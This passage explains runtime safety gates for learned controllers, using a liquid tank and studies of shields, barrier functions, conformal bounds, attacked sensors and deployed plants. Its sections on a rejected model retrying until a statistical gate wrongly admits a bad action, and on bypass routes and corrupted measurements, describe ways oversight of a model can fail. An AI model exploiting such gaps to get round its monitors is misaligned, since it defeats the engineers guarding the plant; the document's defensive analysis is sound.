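Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and forbids only actions that could lead to a violation under the simplified model. Both results depend on that model covering everything the real plant can do. If the inflow could reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve when the tank holds 93 litres could raise the level to 102 litres, above the tank's 100-litre capacity. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the software counts any behaviour that contradicts its model as a win for the valve player. Of the later papers, *Shields to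 Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) presents shields with probabilistic guarantees, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents robust shields.

### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind chooses among separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve. If the valve can take any position, a gate can instead reduce the flow gradually as the plant nears an unsafe state.

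The engineer first defines a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The gate then enforces the barrier condition,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes. The engineer chooses α, a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the edge of the safe set, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. At the edge it is zero, so h may not fall any further.

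*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which restricts the system only at the edge of the safe set. Some later versions did not let h fall anywhere in the set, which would mean that the level in a tank could never rise. The barrier condition avoids this, and Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies it keeps the system in the safe set. If noise or a modelling error pushes the system out, the same controller drives it back.

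For the example tank, let h = 99.5 − level, which keeps half a point in reserve for the closing valve. If nothing is flowing out, h falls exactly as fast as the tank fills, so the barrier condition becomes

filling rate ≤ α(h).

With α(h) = 0.1 × h, the permitted filling rates are as follows.

| Level | h | Highest permitted rate (points a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 15.5 | 1.55, so no restriction, since the inlet can deliver only 0.5 |
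| 94.5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 97% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The choice of α determines how early the gate starts to interfere. If α(h) were 2 × h, the model could fill the tank at full speed up to 99.25%, but the gate would then have to cut the flow twice as fast as the valve can close. The half-point reserve would absorb the delay in this case. Without it, the tank could overflow even though the gate satisfies the condition in theory.

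The gate also needs a rule for choosing among the permitted actions. Ames and colleagues choose the one closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u is the action that reaches the actuators. With a single inlet, the solution is the lower of the proposed rate and the permitted rate. If the model proposes 0.5 at a level of 97%, the gate passes on 0.25.

With several actuators, the optimisation also determines how to divide the correction among them. Suppose the tank also has a drain that the model can control, and the model proposes an inflow of 0.5 and no drainage. The numerically smallest change that brings the net rate down to 0.25 is to cut the inflow to 0.375 and open the drain to 0.125, but this would be a poor choice if the drain led to a river. Engineers have to rule out such actions or penalise them more heavily in the optimisation.

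### When a rejected model tries again

The checks described so far always give the right answer if the level and the plant model are correct. Many gates for learned models instead use a statistical test, which sometimes admits a bad action. The gate might simulate each proposal several times with random disturbances, or have another learned model score it.

In September 2026, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a preprint, pointed out that a low error rate for each proposal doesn't protect the plant if the model can try again. Suppose the test wrongly admits 5% of bad actions, and every action the model proposes is bad. If the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one bad action gets through in k tries is

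1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Repeated tests made a false trip on the tank almost certain for the same reason. A model does not have to be hostile to exploit the gate in this way. Planning software routinely generates many candidates and uses the first one that passes.

The figures assume that the test's mistakes are independent. If the test makes the same mistake about every candidate, the probability stays at 5% regardless of the number of tries. If no two mistakes coincide, the probabilities add up, reaching 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. Engineers will rarely know which case applies, but they could limit the model to 50 tries and tighten the test to an error rate of 0.1%, which keeps the total at or below 5% in every case. That guarantee is lost if someone raises the number of tries without tightening the test again.

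### Certifying a set of actions at once

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate compute the full set of permitted actions before it checks any proposal. The gate makes an error if that set contains even one bad action. If the probability of such an error is at most 5%, the chance that a bad action gets through is also at most 5%, even after a thousand tries at the same decision, because every try is checked against the same set.

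At a level of 97%, for example, the tank gate can calculate that filling may continue for at most

(100 − 97) / 0.5 − 1 = 5 minutes.

The gate rejects every request for more than five minutes, no matter how many the model sends. Requests for ten, then eight, then six minutes will all fail.

The gate works only if the model has no way around it. Wan and colleagues' no-bypass condition requires the plant to carry out a proposal only if it belongs to the certified set, and to use the fallback otherwise. The set also must not depend on unverified information from the model, except to make the set smaller, which is harmless. Skipping the check when the model outputs high confidence is a bypass, because a bad model can output high confidence every time. A forgotten maintenance connection from the model's computer to the valve would also be a bypass.

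In the main theorem, an action is "viable" if it keeps the plant within its limits and leaves the fallback possible, which is the recoverability requirement again.

The first part concerns a single decision. Across all possible models, the highest probability that a non-viable proposal reaches the plant equals the probability that the certified set contains a non-viable action. It can't be higher, because a proposal reaches the plant only if it is in the set. It can't be lower, because one of the possible models has access to the true state of the plant and proposes a non-viable action whenever the set contains one.

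The second part covers a run of T decisions:

probability of a violation ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η.

Each ᾱ is an upper bound on the gate's risk of certifying a bad set at one decision, and η is the risk that the engineers' argument for the fallback fails. No term in the formula describes the model, so the bound stays the same even if the plant's owner replaces the model mid-run or the model is trying to cause an accident. A worse model will, however, make the plant use its fallback more often.

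The sum can get large under continuous control. A gate that decides once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year. If each decision carries a risk of one in a million, the gate adds 0.53 to the bound over the year. Reducing that to 0.01 would require a risk below about one in 50 million per decision. A gate that uses fixed arithmetic on an exactly known level adds nothing to the sum, which is a strong reason to avoid statistical tests in the gate.

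### What the theorem leaves to the engineers

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| At one decision, the worst possible model is exactly as dangerous as the certified set's chance of containing a bad action | Proved, if there is no bypass |
| Over a whole run, the risk is at most the sum of the gate's risks plus η | Proved, if there is no bypass and the fallback argument holds |
| Engineers know which actions are viable in each state | Assumed |
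| The argument for the fallback fails with probability at most η, whichever model is running | Assumed |
| The model has no other route to the actuator | Assumed |
| A plant is safe only if it certifies whole sets of actions | Not claimed, because a non-viable action doesn't always cause an accident |

The assumption about the fallback is the most demanding because it has to hold however often the model triggers the fallback. Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks once in every 100 closures. The chance of a stuck valve in a year is 1% with a good model that causes one emergency closure, but 63% with a bad model that causes 100. The theorem applies only if η covers the bad model. Replacing the model without a new safety argument is therefore reasonable only if the original argument allowed for constant use of the fallback.

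This may be why Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They expect runtime assurance to add to engineers' confidence in a system, but they don't consider it a substitute for having some confidence in the untrusted controller.

The preprint contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence about how many real plants could meet its assumptions. Its theorem also covers only one gate. If the tank had two inlets, each with its own gate, both gates could permit another minute of filling when the level was at 99%. Either inlet alone would raise the level to 100%, but together they would raise it to 101%. The preprint also proves a limit on what any gate can achieve when it cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one.

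### Letting the monitor use the model's outputs

Safety engineers normally keep a model's outputs out of the monitor, so that one mistake can't affect both. With so little information, the monitor has to be cautious and often intervenes when there is no danger. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) sets out conditions under which the monitor may use some of the model's outputs.

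Their design extends an earlier one for self-driving cars, Perception Simplex, in which a monitor guards against obstacles that the car's learned software misses. The monitor groups the points measured by a lidar, a laser distance sensor. A formula gives the minimum height at which an obstacle is guaranteed to be detected at each distance, and engineers can use it to derive a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the monitor finds an obstacle that the learned software has missed, it stops the car. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it also brakes for harmless obstacles beside the car's path.

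In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor receives lane boundaries from the learned software and uses them to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Whether the monitor may use an output of the learned software depends on how that output relates to obstacle detection, the function the monitor guards.

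- An independent output is acceptable. Lane detection qualifies because it does not feed obstacle detection and obstacle detection does not feed it.
- An output that feeds obstacle detection is forbidden, since a fault in it could disable the detector and the monitor together.
- Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because using them would create a feedback loop that their analysis doesn't cover.

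When the monitor rejects an action, it can also report the broken limit back to the learned software and request another proposal. If that one fails too, the fallback takes over. The second try adds no risk under the proof's assumption that the monitor never passes an unsafe action. If the monitor used a statistical test, the inflation that Wan and colleagues describe would return.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design. When they made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle in the neighbouring lane, Perception Simplex completed the route in one run out of ten and Synergistic Simplex in seven, and neither hit anything. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned software alone crashed every time, while both monitored designs stopped safely every time.

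They tested the second proposal separately, in another simulator, because the first driving model could not accept new limits. With an obstacle in its own lane, the car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

The gain in the neighbouring-lane test is large, but it comes from ten runs of a single scenario, with stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. The assumption of correct lane detection matters most. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, like a car with failed brakes, whether or not the monitor uses the result. This is a fair point, but a car that has misjudged its lane may still benefit from a monitor that stops it before it hits something.

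Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Its designers acknowledge this but call the increase marginal. The size of the increase depends on how often a lane error misleads the monitor. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time without a monitor, and a lane error misleads the monitor half the time. When both functions fail, the risk of an accident is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no monitor, so the increase need not be small.

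Joint failures may not be rare, because both outputs in the simulator came from a single driving model that used the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds the other, so they meet the formal definition of independence, but glare or an unfamiliar road could still make both wrong at once.

### What gates cost

A gate reduces performance somewhat even when it works perfectly. On the example tank the loss is tiny, because the model loses the use of only the top 1% of the tank. In the neighbouring-lane test, the car running the learned software finished in about 10.5 seconds without a monitor, while the monitored cars that finished took about 15. The unmonitored car finished sooner partly because it exceeded the speed at which the monitor could guarantee a stop.

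A Simplex gate that switches back to the model as soon as the danger has passed may have to intervene again moments later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching wears out actuators and interrupts other equipment. The gate can wait before it returns control, as a latched trip does, but then each false alarm stops normal operation for longer. A barrier function avoids abrupt switching because it changes the action gradually. However, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filtered system can settle at an unwanted point. For instance, a robot might stop safely in front of an obstacle instead of going round it, and never reach its target.

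False alarms also make people distrust a gate. During the development of an automatic system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

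Most of the engineering work goes into the fallback. For the tank, engineers have to show that a spring can close one valve within a minute, which they can test directly. If the tank supplied cooling water, the fallback would need to handle both high and low levels, perhaps for hours, using sensors and power that don't fail along with the model. That is close to building a second control system, which would need maintenance and testing even if the plant rarely used it. Where engineers can't justify any fallback, a gate has nothing safe to switch to when it rejects a proposal, so the model should only give advice.

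## When the gate itself depends on an estimate

The gates described so far used the tank's true level. A real gate gets the level from a gauge or a model, so if that value is wrong, the gate can calculate correctly and still permit an overflow.

### Margins for estimation error

A gate that decides once a minute can safely permit another minute of filling if the true level is at most 99%. Suppose it reads an estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and engineers allow one wrong permission in a million decisions. A normally distributed error falls more than 4.75 standard deviations below the truth with that probability, so the gate needs a margin of

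4.75 × 2 = 9.5 points,

and it must stop permitting filling at a reading of about 89.5%. With a perfect gauge, the gate put only the top 1% of the tank out of reach.

If the errors are independent, averaging 60 one-second estimates would shrink the margin to about 1.2 points. With another quarter of a point for the delay, the gate could permit filling up to a reading of about 97.5%.

A bias does much more damage. If the estimate is 15 points too low, the tank overflows at a reading of 85%, below the gate's limit of 89.5%. To allow for that bias as well, engineers would have to stop filling at 74.5%, almost ten points below the setpoint. A larger bias would still cause an overflow, so a margin works only if engineers have bounded the size of the error in advance.

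### Two tanks that look the same

No cleverer gate can escape this problem entirely. Consider two possible states of the tank, one in which another minute of filling is safe and one in which it would cause an overflow. Wan and colleagues prove that every gate must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the gate's risk in the unsafe state, meaning the highest probability that it certifies a set containing a bad action.
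- β is the probability that the gate refuses to permit filling in the safe state.
- δ measures how different the two states look to the gate. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event the gate can observe. It is 0 if the data look the same in both states and 1 if they always tell the states apart.

In the safe state, the gate permits filling with probability 1 − β. Changing to the unsafe state can lower that probability by at most δ, so the gate still permits filling with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Permitting filling in the unsafe state is an error with probability α, so α ≥ 1 − β − δ.

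Now suppose the gauge has stuck at 84%. The level really is 84% in one tank, but it is 99.5% in the other. The readings are identical, so δ = 0. A gate that permits filling in 95% of safe cases (β = 0.05) must then wrongly permit it in at least 95% of unsafe ones. Neither more computing power nor watching the same gauge for longer helps. Software might detect that the gauge has stuck, because healthy readings scatter, but this would not reveal which tank it is, so the gate could only refuse to fill either one.

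With a working but noisy gauge, δ lies between 0 and 1. For levels of 98% and 100% and a standard deviation of 2 points, δ is 0.38. A gate with a one-in-a-million risk at 100% must therefore refuse at least 62% of the time at 98%. The gate with its cut-off at 89.5% refuses far more often than that, permitting filling at 98% only about once in 100,000 decisions.

The gate needs information that the gauge does not provide. A float switch at 95%, independent of the gauge, should be in one position when the level is 84% and in the other when it is 99.5%. If the switch never moves too early and fails to move one time in a hundred, it raises δ to 0.99, and α + β can fall to 0.01.

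The gate can also probe the plant by taking an action and checking the response. If it closes the inlet and opens a drain for ten minutes, the reading should fall unless the gauge is stuck. But a gauge that reads 15 points low passes this test, because its reading falls by about the right amount. A fuller tank drains faster under gravity, but only about 9% faster at 99% full than at 84%. Over a five-point fall, the difference is less than half a point, which measurement noise can easily hide. For one common kind of noisy measurement, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of observations. Repeating the available probes does not help if none of them can distinguish the two states at all.

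When the gate gets no new information, the work of Wan and colleagues leaves three ways to operate under worst-case safety rules. Engineers can rule out the unsafe state in the design, for example with an overflow pipe at 95% that carries away more than the inlet can deliver. The gate can permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as draining the tank. Otherwise, it must use the fallback. A plant that accepts a stated risk can also fill the tank anyway and count the risk.

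### How risk adds up over decisions

A gate that decides once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If engineers allow a total annual risk of 0.001 and divide it equally, each decision may carry a risk of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. For the normally distributed error, this requires a margin of 6.5 standard deviations, or 13 points. A gate that decides every second can permit filling up to a true level of about 99.5%, so with this margin it would have to stop filling at a reading of 86.4%. When the true level is at its normal 84%, about one reading in nine is above that limit. Engineers are also unlikely to have enough data to check whether the error still follows a normal distribution so far from its mean.

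Adding the risks in this way treats each decision as a new chance to be wrong about the level. The level hardly changes in a second, though, so the same evidence can support many decisions. Wan and colleagues use a band that contains the true level at every moment of the whole period, with a probability of at least 1 − Γ. If the gate uses fixed arithmetic to permit only actions that are safe at every level in the band, then

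probability of a violation ≤ Γ + η,

where η is again the risk that the argument for the fallback fails. The number of decisions no longer appears.

A dipstick shows how one measurement can cover many decisions. Suppose an operator measures 84% by hand, with a 1-in-10,000 chance that the true level is more than half a point higher. The inlet adds at most half a point a minute. Unless the dipstick reading was wrong, the true level after t minutes of filling is at most

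84.5 + 0.5 × t.

The gate can use this bound for 30 minutes of filling, and the 1,800 decisions it makes in that time all share a single 1-in-10,000 risk. When the bound reaches 99.5%, the gate stops until someone measures again, so the risk grows with the number of measurements rather than the number of decisions.

The band is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. A band based on Buncefield's earlier pipeline flow would have failed when the flow rose without the supervisors' knowledge. Statisticians can also build bands called confidence sequences from a stream of noisy readings, but if the quantity keeps changing, they need further assumptions about how it changes. A gate that depends on several quantities needs a band that holds for all of them together. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% interval, all 13 intervals are right only 51% of the time.

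### Conformal prediction

The margin of 9.5 points was based on the assumption that the model's errors follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction instead sets a margin from the model's recorded errors, whatever their distribution. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version, which keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. To find a level that the tank should exceed only 1% of the time, an engineer would proceed as follows.

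1. Finish training the model and freeze it.
2. Collect 999 new pairs of a model estimate and an accurate dipstick measurement.
3. Subtract each estimate from its measurement, so that a positive error means the model read too low.
4. Sort the errors and take the 990th smallest. In general, for n errors and a failure rate of α, this is number (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
5. Add that error to every new estimate.

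If the 990th error is 4.7 points, an estimate of 88% gets an upper bound of 92.7%.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the next error is just like the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are sorted by size. The bound fails only if the new error is among the ten largest, which has a probability of 1%. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, so the model can be a neural network.

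The precise term for "just like the old ones" is exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the 1,000 measurements stays the same whatever order they come in. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) interprets exchangeability in industrial terms as a stable process under control.

An engineer needs more calibration measurements to guarantee a smaller risk. A risk of one in a million requires 999,999 measurements, and with fewer the method returns an infinite bound. At one dipstick reading a day, collecting them would take about 2,700 years.

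The guarantee is also an average over all the conditions the plant meets, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls marginal coverage. If the tank is above 88% only 1% of the time, the bound could fail every time the tank is that full and still meet its 99% target. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that coverage was especially low near the control limits, where a correct interval matters most. It warns that improving coverage there could make the intervals too wide to be useful.

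One remedy is to calibrate separately for each operating condition. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for software agents that predict when machines need maintenance, does this on data from several operating conditions. On the tank, engineers could calibrate separately for levels above 88%, but they would need enough measurements at those levels, and a well-run plant has few.

### Calibration under drift

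Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when the process changes. Barber and colleagues tested it on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, using prices and demand to predict how much electricity moved between two states. The intervals should have contained the true value 90% of the time but did so only 85.2% of the time, and coverage stayed low for a long stretch in the middle of the period. When they shuffled the same data into random order, which makes the data exchangeable, coverage rose to 89.9%.

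A change of population can do far more damage. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease. Coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on test data from the original source, against a target of 90%, but was below 25% for all five models on patients from another source. An engineer who calibrates a level model on one tank and installs it on another risks the same kind of failure.

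Barber and colleagues reduce the loss by giving older measurements less weight. They prove that

loss of coverage ≤ (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weight on old measurement i is wᵢ, between 0 and 1. The distance dᵢ, on the same scale as δ, measures how much the distribution of the data changes if that measurement and the new one swap places. Low weights on measurements from before a change therefore keep the loss small. On the electricity data, weighting each measurement 1% less than the next raised coverage to 89.0%.

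But low weights also leave less data. With those weights, a long record counts for about as much as 100 equally weighted measurements, so it cannot support a failure rate below 1%. Any coverage lost to drift adds to the intended failure rate rather than multiplying it. If drift reduces coverage by five percentage points, an intended failure rate of 10% rises to 15%, and a rate of one in a million rises to about one in twenty.

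Another approach, adaptive conformal inference, widens the interval after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success, which limits the long-run failure rate even under drift. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses it in a gate. But the software has to obtain the true value after each prediction, and even prompt feedback comes after the error. If the only true levels come from a daily dipstick reading, the tank can overflow many hours before the first correction. Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler (2026), in *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams*, compared four methods that update as data arrive. Adapting the model as well as the interval helped considerably under drift, but the method that tracks the error cut-off directly could still have worse coverage after abrupt changes.

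A new controller can also invalidate the calibration. Suppose engineers calibrate the bound while an old model keeps the tank between 80% and 86% full, and a new model then fills it to 95%, where foam disturbs the gauge. The errors change even though the gauge and the gate have not. Wan and colleagues point out that calibrating on one controller's normal operation does not by itself justify a safety guarantee for every controller.

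### Barrier functions with an error allowance

Once engineers have a bound on the error, they have to build it into the gate's rule. Barrier functions slow the filling as the tank approaches its limit. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adapts them by subtracting an allowance for the worst possible error. The allowance grows with the error bound and, in some systems, with the size of the control action.

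On the tank, the inlet adds liquid at the same rate whatever the level, so the second part drops out. If e is the largest possible error, the earlier rule becomes

filling rate ≤ 0.1 × (99.5 − reading − e).

With e = 9.5, the earlier rule moves down by 9.5 points, so the gate starts to slow the filling at a reading of 85% and stops it at 90%. Dean and colleagues prove that the true state stays safe if e is an upper bound on the estimation error. A normally distributed error has no upper bound, so on the tank the proof holds only while the error is below 9.5 points. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a similar idea for gates that simulate their fallback. It shrinks the safe set so that whenever the estimated state is inside the smaller set, the true state is inside the original one.

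The allowance is harder to choose when the right action depends on the unknown state. If a robot may be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, no single steering direction suits both positions. A gate that allows only actions that are safe for every possible position can therefore leave the robot stuck. Using the estimated position with a fixed allowance lets the robot move but may steer it into the obstacle.

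*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares such gates in 1,000 simulated flights of a small drone past an obstacle. Each flight had a constant, randomly chosen error within a known bound. The table shows the results for the larger of the two error levels the paper reports in detail.

| Gate | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time |
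|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% |
| Barrier function without an allowance | 17.7% | 0% |
| Small fixed allowance | 15.5% | 0% |
| Large fixed allowance | 3.8% | 0% |
| Allowance that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% |
| One action safe for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% |
| Rober and colleagues' worst-case design | 0% | 0% |
| Rober and colleagues' learned design | 0% | 0% |

The fixed allowances come from *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), and their poor results show how hard it is to choose an allowance by hand. Rober and colleagues' worst-case design allows for every possible state when it predicts how the drone will move by itself, but uses only the estimate to decide which way to steer. After choosing an action, the gate can check whether that action is provably safe for every possible state. The learned design replaces part of this calculation with a neural network and is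 about four times as fast, but it has no such proof.

They also tested the learned design on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, with an added sideways error of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided two obstacles in all ten runs, compared with seven out of ten for the barrier function without an allowance. Ten runs are too few to measure the difference well. In all these tests, the gates that allowed for error had a bound that covered it, but a plant has no such bound when its gauge drifts unnoticed.

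### Unfamiliar inputs

An error bound is unreliable for inputs unlike those in the calibration data, so a gate can reject an estimate when its input looks unusual. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* describes a ranking method for this. Suppose software estimates a tank's level from camera images. It scores 999 ordinary images by how unusual each one is, then scores each new image the same way. The new image's p-value is the share of all 1,000 images, including the new one, that are at least as unusual as the new image.

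If the gate rejects images with a p-value of 1% or less, it will reject about 1% of ordinary images. At one image a second, that is about 36 false alarms an hour. With 999 reference images, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, and a threshold set there would still produce three or four false alarms an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row would help little, because successive images of the same tank are rarely independent.

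The method controls false alarms, but it cannot be used to predict how many dangerous inputs will get through, because that depends on what goes wrong. For example, an image of foam may score as ordinary if the score depends mainly on brightness. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) cites a learned detector of false data in mobile networks that caught between 62% and 99% of attacks, depending on how far the attacker had exaggerated the values.

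Familiar inputs can also lead to wrong estimates. If a level gauge drifts slowly while the control loop holds its reading at 84%, the gauge keeps reporting the most common value in the plant's records. The absence of an alarm from the detector then provides no evidence about the true level.

### Monitors that learn the risk

A monitor can also learn, from past or simulated runs, how likely the current situation is to end in an accident. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) builds such monitors on hidden Markov models. These describe a system as states the monitor cannot observe directly, with a probability for each move from one state to another. An ordinary version estimates each probability from how often the move appears in the data, so a rare but dangerous move may get a probability far too low.

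Skurka and colleagues instead keep a range for each probability, which is wide where data are scarce. Their monitor reports the highest risk possible within those ranges. They compared this cautious version and the ordinary one with an ideal monitor that had the same observations and the correct probabilities. In a simulation in which one robot watches another, the ordinary version underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, though usually only slightly. The cautious version almost always overestimated it. In a simulation designed to contain very rare situations, the ordinary version sometimes gave dangerous sequences a low risk.

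A simple regression and a neural network with conformal prediction, which both learned the risk directly from data without a model of the system, did worse. Skurka and colleagues suggest that the neural network did badly because it was designed for deterministic systems.

The cautious monitor's guarantee holds only if engineers list all the relevant states in advance. For the tank, that list would have to include a stuck gauge. When Skurka and colleagues left out some variables in a simulated board game, even the cautious version underestimated some risks. The method also scaled poorly. The largest simulation, of an aircraft landing while vehicles crossed the runway, did not finish within twelve hours. On the second largest, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's.

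### Corrupted measurements

Engineers can measure the rate of random errors, but an attacker who alters the measurements can choose the errors that do the most harm. Conformal bounds don't hold in that case, because deliberately altered data are not exchangeable with the calibration data. *ConfGuard* therefore does not treat its intervals as probabilities at run time. Cryptographic signatures can show which device sent a value, but not that the value is correct.

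Al-Eryani considers a monitor facing an attacker who controls any q of the measurement channels. With noiseless measurements, the monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting a plant that is well within its limits only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the state. This condition is both necessary and sufficient when the attacker can steer the plant into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.

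A tank with four level gauges shows why the number is 2q. An attacker who controls two gauges can make them read 84% while the other two correctly read 99%. The gate cannot determine which pair is false, so it cannot distinguish a safe tank from an unsafe one, and δ is again 0. A fifth gauge would give the correct readings a majority. If gauges are the only source of information, the gate needs at least three to withstand one corrupted gauge and five to withstand two. Flow meters can replace some of the gauges if their data also determine the level.

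The monitor needs only enough of the state to tell which side of the safety limit the plant is on. In Al-Eryani's simulated mobile network, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when the limit applied to each cell separately, and three when the limit applied to the total load. For some other limits, the number it could tolerate did not change.

Channels that an attacker cannot reach help more. If they can determine the answer by themselves, it doesn't matter if every other channel is corrupt. In the simulated network, three such channels were enough, though their positions mattered as well as their number. On the tank, one hard-wired float switch can show whether the level has passed 95%, even if an attacker has altered every networked gauge. A monitor that reads only the model's own messages can't tolerate any corruption, because it has nothing to check them against.

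When the condition fails, the safest design is a monitor that checks every state consistent with the data and trips if any of them is too close to the limit. In Al-Eryani's simulation of one attack, a monitor that used a single state chosen by the attacker let the load reach 53 times the limit. The monitor that checked every state switched to the fallback in time, and the load peaked at 58% of the limit. A monitor using a conventional least-squares estimate also switched in time, but it has no guarantee against other attacks. With noisy measurements, even the monitor that checks every state can fail if it wrongly rules out the true one, so engineers have to include the probability of that mistake in the total risk.

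This design still lets an attacker stop the plant. If two of the tank's four gauges read 84% and the other two read 99%, the gate has to shut the inlet, whichever pair is false.

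## Systems that already work this way

Models already adjust valves, cooling equipment and insulin pumps. Most of these systems use simple protections, such as fixed limits, the plant's existing interlocks and a fallback to ordinary control. Most published results come from the organisations that built or use the systems, except for automated insulin delivery, which researchers have tested in randomised trials.

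### A distillation column in Japan

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Two valves determine the liquid level in the column and how much waste heat it uses. Conventional controllers could not balance the two as the weather changed, so operators adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa.

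In January 2022 the plant's owner, JSR, gave control of the two valves to a model from Yokogawa. The model had learned on a simulator of the plant through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score for good results. It outputs the valve settings directly.

Before giving the model live control, the companies checked it against past operating data, including its behaviour during past problems, and then against live data. Operators then spent six months reading its recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, the model sent its orders directly, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the model and return to conventional control at any time.

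The trial lasted 35 days, in which operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments by hand. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) is slightly more cautious, saying that "basically, no human intervention was required". But people were watching closely. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study based on interviews at the plant, a staff member recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the model, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

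A revised model took over in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. It ran for almost a year before the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the technology (Yokogawa, 2023). By 2026 the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C. ENEOS says the system uses about 40% less steam than manual control did.

The four-year record is long for a learned controller, but it comes entirely from the vendor and its customer. The comparison with manual control does not show how the model would perform against a better conventional controller. These accounts all omit how often the rule-based limits or the interlocks intervened, so it is hard to tell how much of the good record is due to the model and how much to those safeguards.

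The learned agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant use the same algorithm, according to Yokogawa (2025). Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how engineers trained the agents on a simulator, then extended their control in three phases. Cook (2025) reports that the plant used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less power. These figures are early, because a detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project in October 2025.

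### Cooling Google's data centres

In August 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the post *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, which describes a system that controls the cooling of several Google data centres. An earlier version only made recommendations, which operators carried out. In the newer version, software in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of cooling settings would affect energy use, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits.

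The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the action it chooses against limits set by the data centre's operators. The local control system checks the action again, against its own limits, before carrying it out. If the AI system has to give up control, the local system goes back to ordinary rules rather than switching the cooling off, which would make the servers overheat. Operators can also take over whenever they want.

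The confidence filter is one of the few working systems that act on a model's own uncertainty. A bad action could still pass the filter if the network is overconfident. But the filter can only remove actions, which is the only use of unverified model output that Wan and colleagues allow in a gate. The local check also does not depend on the network's confidence.

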